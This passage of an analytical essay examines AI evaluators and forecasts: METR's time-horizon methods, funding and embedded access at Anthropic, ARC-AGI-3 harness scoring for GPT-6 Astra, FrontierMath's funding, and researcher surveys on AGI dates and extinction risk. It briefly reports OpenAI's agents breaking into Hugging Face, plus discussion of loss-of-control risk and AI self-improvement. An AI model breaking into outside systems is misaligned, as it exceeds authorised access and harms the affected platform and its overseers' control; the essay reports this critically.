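Critics object that a 50% success rate is too low to matter in most jobs. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% supports this, giving a horizon of about seven seconds. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher reliability. This is a good defence of the growth rate, but it doesn't show what a model can be trusted to do today.

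The 50% figure is also an average over tasks that the model completes with differing reliability. METR gave GPT-5 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for them, but the chart does not identify them.

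Task selection is a harder problem because nearly all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a computer can often check the answer. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different absolute levels, though it acknowledged that the data were often less robust. METR now expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a single "AI time horizon" has no meaning unless the field is stated.

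The choice of tasks affects the results even within software. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. METR attributed the new trend to tasks of a slightly different difficulty, and said this happens when one updates tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria".

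Real work is also messier than a test. A programmer has to find out what a client wants, avoid breaking a colleague's code and decide when the job is done. METR acknowledges most of this. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also warns that its human times reflect a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and that someone familiar with the code would be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore falls short of a day of an experienced employee's work.

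METR has answered these criticisms candidly and often raised them first. The chart is good evidence that models have improved quickly at well-defined computer tasks, but much weaker evidence about when they will do most intellectual work, because that step depends on features that METR leaves out of its tasks.

### Who pays METR, and who works there

METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR says on its "About" page that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models), and it needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists 15 reports on particular models. METR produced 12 of them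 in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR has a broad range of donors, including AISI, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also runs its tests on Inspect, AISI's free software, so the two organisations are not fully independent when AISI cites METR's data as support for its own trend.

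Other donors come from the EA world. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, a Spanish-language profile, lists Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among them. It also reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that Joe Benton had just arrived from Anthropic. At least one contributor has moved from METR to an AI company, as the original time-horizon paper gives their affiliation as "Anthropic. Work done at METR".

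*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair up to a point, but accountants can withdraw because many others can take their place. METR's disclosure and conflict-of-interest policy let readers discount its findings but don't remove the conflict.

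Bass (2026) made a stronger accusation on social media on 14 September, claiming that METR depends financially on Anthropic's stock price. He said that Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that the foundation supports the organisations that fund METR. This would compromise METR only if the foundation holds the shares, METR receives enough of the foundation's money to miss it, and METR's staff have some reason to think that a harsh report could cost them that money.

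METR's donor list doesn't rule out money from Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. It names neither, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine gifts from donors whom METR does not identify. The list also gives no amounts. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reproduces a grant record showing $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic, so METR has received money from at least one person with a stake in the company, though the grant equals less than 1% of what METR raised in those six months of 2026.

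None of this supports Bass's conclusion that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass's argument shows at most that Anthropic shareholders fund METR, and a gift from a shareholder isn't a payment from the company. The claim that METR depends on Good Ventures remains unproven. American private foundations must publish tax returns listing their investments and grants, so these can show what Good Ventures holds and whom it pays directly. METR could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing the size of each large donation and asking the pooled funds that give to it where their money came from.

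### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had given METR access to investigate how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

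The difficult negotiations were over what reviewers could publish. Both companies had sought significant control over this, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol had already needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the report as "robust formal oversight".

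Anthropic offered better terms in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators got less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

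In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, but it would struggle to do this work without Anthropic's tokens and access, so it is hard to call METR operationally independent. Gyges had objected in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October terms protect what METR writes while it has access, but METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal right to that access.

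A report published on 5 November showed how much redactions can matter. METR had begun the work separately, before the embedding pledge, and examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. On Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

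In spring 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the four participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

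Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the argument also suits a company protecting trade secrets. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might well have welcomed the news that its progress had doubled.

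Commentators quickly drew larger conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, with "no clear bottlenecks in the way". Full recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors without human help. He noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR reported finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but outsiders cannot check how hard it looked or what it would have counted as one.

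## ARC Prize, Epoch and the September 2026 claim of AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in April 2024 by the AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that most people can solve but AI systems long could not. Epoch AI, another nonprofit, makes FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days. OpenAI made both tests famous in December 2024 by quoting scores on them when it announced a model called o3. It quoted scores on both again in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI's president thought might be AGI.

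### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, dates from March 2026. It has 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to pick up any human skill as efficiently as a human does. This definition concerns learning, whereas most others concern the work a system can already do. The scoring therefore rewards a player for needing few moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, then

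score = min(1, (*h*/*a*)²)

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that humans can solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. The two percentages measure different things, because the human figure means that people finished every game, and a typical person would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, though anyone can check the logs.

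The baseline is also a little unclear. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but in September ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level. Matching the median player is much easier, so "human parity" could mean two quite different achievements.

Researchers disagree about why AI systems found the games hard. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder took this to mean that seeing the grid was not the obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. If so, the early low scores partly reflected trouble reading the grid, and a high score is weaker evidence of general reasoning.

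### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and hides the rest. It tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games, so called because they pass through the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 for its prize competition. Companies must agree not to keep any data from the tests. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from hidden games. It runs each test once and publishes its testing software and replays of the games.

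Individuals, foundations and AI companies fund ARC Prize, according to its published testing policy. In the policy, ARC Prize promises that sponsors will not see hidden games or influence results, and it requires staff with a stake in a company to stay out of decisions about that company. Three outside academics review the methods but not individual results. Chollet and Knoop also have an interest in a finding that the big companies have not reached AGI, because in January 2025 they launched a start-up, Ndea, to pursue AGI by a different technical route.

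The policy also caps a test run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize reported cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Together they come to about $358,500 at retail prices, a large sum for a foundation that calls itself a "small nonprofit organization" in the policy. The foundation may accept free use of models from the companies it tests. It did not say in its announcement who paid for these runs or why they exceeded the cap. Spending more doesn't seem to have improved the score, since the most expensive runs were among the worst.

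### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model. In ARC-AGI-3 it shows the model each state of the game, relays the model's move and determines how much the model can remember between moves.

In July, OpenAI had complained about ARC Prize's harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still read a log of recent moves and a few brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

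By September ARC Prize was using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. In results ARC Prize published on 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness at a cost of $18,817.

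Memory affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness. The effect does not seem to be limited to Astra. Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gave no further details of that test.

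Both scores are defensible. In March, ARC Prize had kept custom harnesses off its main leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for a particular task. This objection applies only weakly to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI also uses its features in ChatGPT and did not build them for these games. Human players also keep their train of thought between moves. But only the Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on it.

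Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9% beside Standard scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, but not that the other models had used a different one. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's. OpenAI had good reason to know how much the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier it had shown that the same two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

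### What people did with the numbers

OpenAI's launch post claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 but did not call the model AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further, ending a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed out that the phrase was also commercially useful, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

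ARC Prize wrote the same day that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It called the result a major milestone but noted that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

Coverage differed in which score came first. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower one. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison began with 99.9% and then explained the difference. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without the caveat, as many others had. But it overreached in its correction when it wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of" the 99.9% score. Axios' report of the briefing does not mention ARC-AGI-3, so journalists may have made some of that connection themselves.

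On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He did, because Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Marcus also objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition of AGI.

Marcus (2026) was more generous about the benchmark in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the result impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI", and thought the main question was how well the ability would hold up on open-ended work. He also welcomed ARC Prize's finding that Astra had kept track of the games in a compact symbolic notation, since he had campaigned for symbolic methods for nearly a decade.

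The consultancy Forrester quoted both scores and still declared that AGI had arrived, in a form it called "competent". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by a definition the firm published in August 2025, which is better practice than announcing one after the result. But by Forrester's own account, Astra only just passed two of the three criteria. As evidence for one of these, building tools, Forrester cited Python libraries that it said Astra wrote during the 62.7% run, but ARC Prize had observed them in a third set-up, in which Astra had a separate space for running code.

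### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

FrontierMath's problems have answers that a computer can check, so nobody has to grade a proof. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch added an acknowledgement of the funding to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved under 2%.

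Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. This became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied there that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the o3 launch. He accepted that Epoch should have fought harder to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

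Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. Epoch also began to disclose OpenAI's access alongside its results. In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because Epoch used a different set of problems and OpenAI may have used more computing power. Epoch's largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, so Epoch has taken money from people who worry about AI as well as from a company that sells it.

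In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems meant to be harder than the rest of FrontierMath, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch reported on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Epoch deserves credit for publishing this, but companies and reporters had been quoting scores on the faulty version for a year and a half. When the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may therefore come from the corrections, and the old 5% is not strictly comparable with any later score.

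According to OpenAI, Astra solved all but one of the problems in the corrected tier, scoring 97.6% against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could see the solutions to somewhat more than half of the original Tier 4. If a similar share of the corrected set was hidden from the company, Astra must have solved nearly all of the hidden problems too, so prior access cannot explain most of its score. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported later in September that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had managed, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

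Comparisons with rivals were less reliable. Fortune found, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI's launch page first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%. One problem is worth more than two percentage points on a test this small, so the first change amounts to about four problems. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the set-up.

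### Referees with a stake in the match

ARC Prize restrained the claims about Astra. Without its table, the public would have had only OpenAI's 99.9% figure and a footnote, and The Next Web could hardly have written its correction. ARC Prize had a similar effect in July, when Alberto used Sol's low score to temper excitement about that model in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. State institutes such as AISI could not have filled this role because they test for dangerous abilities, not for AGI.

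But the foundation had also encouraged for years the inference that it disowned in September. ARC Prize (2025) listed "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among the aims of its competition. After the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its headline to the foundation, and quoted Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, so a reader who remembered that headline could fairly conclude that the test had signalled AGI's arrival.

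Both nonprofits also provided quotations for the launch. OpenAI's post quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on Astra beating the human baseline on 96% of levels, which it did on the Provider Adapter, but the quotation doesn't mention a harness. Greg Burnham of Epoch contributed the phrase "end of one era, start of another". Neither man called Astra AGI, and both may have been sincere. But far more people would have seen ARC Prize's praise on OpenAI's website than the disclaimer on its own.

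Forrester accuses independent judges of changing the standard whenever a system meets it. ARC Prize reasonably answers that a system that fails at something ordinary people can do lacks some human ability, while a system that passes has shown only that it has that one. On this view no ARC-AGI score could ever establish AGI, although the test's name suggests that one could. The foundation could reply to Forrester more convincingly by stating in advance what evidence, on which harness, would persuade it that a system is AGI. Its plans for the next benchmark make the complaint harder to dismiss, because it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people would do badly at both, so failing such a test would not show that a system falls short of a human.

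## Surveys of AI researchers on AGI dates and extinction

Because benchmarks such as ARC-AGI can only test systems that exist, people who want to know when AGI will arrive, or how dangerous it will be, often turn to surveys of AI researchers. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the project, asks researchers when machines will outperform people and how likely AI is to end in catastrophe.

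### Who gets asked

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Conference and journal reviewers, not AI Impacts, indirectly decided who counted as an expert, so the team could not hand-pick people who agreed with it. A doctoral student with one accepted paper could take part, but the survey excluded researchers whose only paper had been rejected, engineers at companies that keep their work secret, and safety researchers who publish only on forums. Half of the respondents had worked in their main area of AI for five years or less. An accepted paper is good evidence that someone can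 do machine-learning research, but little evidence that they can forecast or that they know about bioweapons or labour markets.

The fourth survey's team thinks its sample underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which publish less and less at these venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. If these researchers, who work with the newest models, share their employers' expectations of rapid progress, the survey's dates are later than they would be with a representative sample.

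### The extinction questions

In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the general wording but added "within the next 100 years". Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at everything, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

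| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the answers to the general question covered 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, depending on which direct question they saw.

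Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But respondents who were asked about loss of control gave higher estimates on average, and a difference in means this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the wording had no effect. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

All three direct questions also cover outcomes other than extinction, such as a world in which people survive but machines permanently run everything. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

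### Two dates for nearly the same event

The survey's main measure of progress is "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the technology. Both definitions are stricter than the working definition of AGI used so far, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than human workers.

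In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the chance that machines would be able to do every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, making incisions and deciding when to stop. If machines do all of these better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what part of the job is left. Full automation should therefore arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier, but the researchers forecast it 69 years later.

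Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of all occupations than for all tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

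The dates also depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the others how likely the event was within a given number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method gave a 50% date 17 years away and the second 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

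But this date leaves out the answers about occupations. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged that the equivalent date from the previous survey was "biasedly not including" them. Headlines can easily omit this caveat. In 2024, for example, VentureBeat announced a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years.

AI Impacts turned each person's three answers into a curve showing how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. 2047 is the year in which the average reaches 50%, not the date that the middle respondent gave. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist review of the field, blurs this distinction by calling the figure a "median estimate", though it also warns that different framings produce substantially different results.

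### Newer surveys, other definitions

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved to 2042, and the year for every occupation moved to 2098, so the unexplained gap was still 56 years.

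The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean, which is a better guide to the change here, rose by only about two percentage points, to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. In the fourth survey, 51% did so across the three wordings.

Respondents answered in December 2024, three months before METR first published its time-horizon chart, and the results appeared 21 months after the responses. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but lists the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, on the same page.

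The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, alongside experienced forecasters and members of the public, and scores their predictions as the outcomes become known. The institute, rather than conference reviewers, decides who counts as an expert. According to Portfolio, the experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The median expert still expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

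The institute has also asked the experts to predict what other panel members will say, which is different from predicting what machines will do. One of its reports presented an average forecast that 23% of the panel would see "rapid" progress by 2030 as the probability of such progress. The institute corrected the text after a reader objected.

A looser definition of AGI than the one AI Impacts uses gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The median answer was therefore roughly 2030.

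These groups can't be ranked from bold to cautious by their dates, because they used different definitions and answered at different times. One researcher could consistently give 2030 for the Cybernews definition and 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Members of a single panel can disagree just as much. According to the 2026 review, in 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving, by 2040, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics), while another quarter gave it 30%.

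### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts' risk estimates differ. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew various technical terms.

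Field found two groups of beliefs that tended to go together. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others overstated the danger. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and gave safety research a higher priority. The first group knew less about the AI safety literature, while the second knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

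"Two clusters" may be too strong a description. Field linked beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in another. People spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried could produce the same pattern. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which Field gives as his own affiliation. Their answers were very different from everyone else's, so they may account for much of the link between knowing the literature and worrying.

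Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would improve communication about safety. That is reasonable advice, but his data can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. One of his main figures also differs between the abstract and the table. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it.

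In the survey, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both, even though the two seem to conflict. These people may well have had a consistent view, for example that the risk is real but smaller than newspapers suggest. A reporter could use the same answers to write that experts are alarmed or that they are sceptical.

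### How 5% became a forecast

The 5% figure is an example of a survey result that changed as it was reported to the public. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents (about 1,560 people) gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. AI Impacts' own summary stayed close to the data, saying that median respondents put "5% or more" on AI leading to human extinction or similar.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* then reported that, according to over 1,500 researchers, there was a 5% chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. The "over 1,500" probably comes from those 1,560 people. If so, the article changed "at least 5%" to "5%". It also left out "or similar" and made a range of opinions sound like a shared forecast.

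By September 2026, several different figures of 10% were circulating. One was the new AI Impacts median, and another came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes Hubinger's estimate to "researchers" and changes the period to "this decade", which would bring the deadline forward by several years.

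NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cited a different 10%, from a panel of more than 270 experts. This was their estimate of the chance that, without further safeguards, an AI disaster would cause over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. One severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses without threatening humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes the panel of 272, also used a different entry rule. Members needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or policy think tank, or at least three substantive research contributions. The panel therefore included many people whose job is to think about what could go wrong.

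Bloomberg made a similar leap that month in an article asking whether AI would kill us all. It answered by citing the Forecasting Research Institute, but the institute had asked its panel about a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of the article on Insider.gr.

### The 85% who did not reply

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had ignored the 2023 survey and would have given lower figures. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance over the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so it is unlikely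 that enthusiasts produced the result.

The median could be sensitive to a modest bias in who replied. If only half of all the invited researchers would have given an "extremely bad" outcome at least 5%, that half would have had to reply about 1.4 times as often as the others, say 17% of them against 13%, to make up 57.8% of the respondents. Differences of that size do occur, since women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate. The true median could be somewhat below 5%.

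The bias would have to be far larger to account for all of the concern. On the same question, 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If only 5% of the researchers surveyed held that view, they would need to have been nearly twelve times as likely to reply as the rest. The survey is therefore good evidence that a substantial minority of published AI researchers take the risk seriously, though it is weak evidence for any exact figure.

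An audience drawn by the topic gave very different answers from the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to an adapted version of the general question from the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years since the researchers' survey, but much of the difference probably comes from who attends such an event.

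AI Impacts has criticised a larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its 4% response rate and for apparently excluding about 20% of completed questionnaires. Its own fourth survey had a 10% response rate and excluded 23% of the people who replied. The stated reason for excluding them, that they should not have been invited, is sound, but readers need to know how AI Impacts identified them.

### Small probabilities and weak records

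People are bad at judging small probabilities, and an experiment by Karger and colleagues suggests that their errors can be very large. The researchers gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Those graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than the other graduates' estimates. AI Impacts answers that someone who means a ten-thousandth of a percent would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher figures. The rounding argument is persuasive about what people intended to write, but it doesn't establish that they would give the same answer after seeing the examples.

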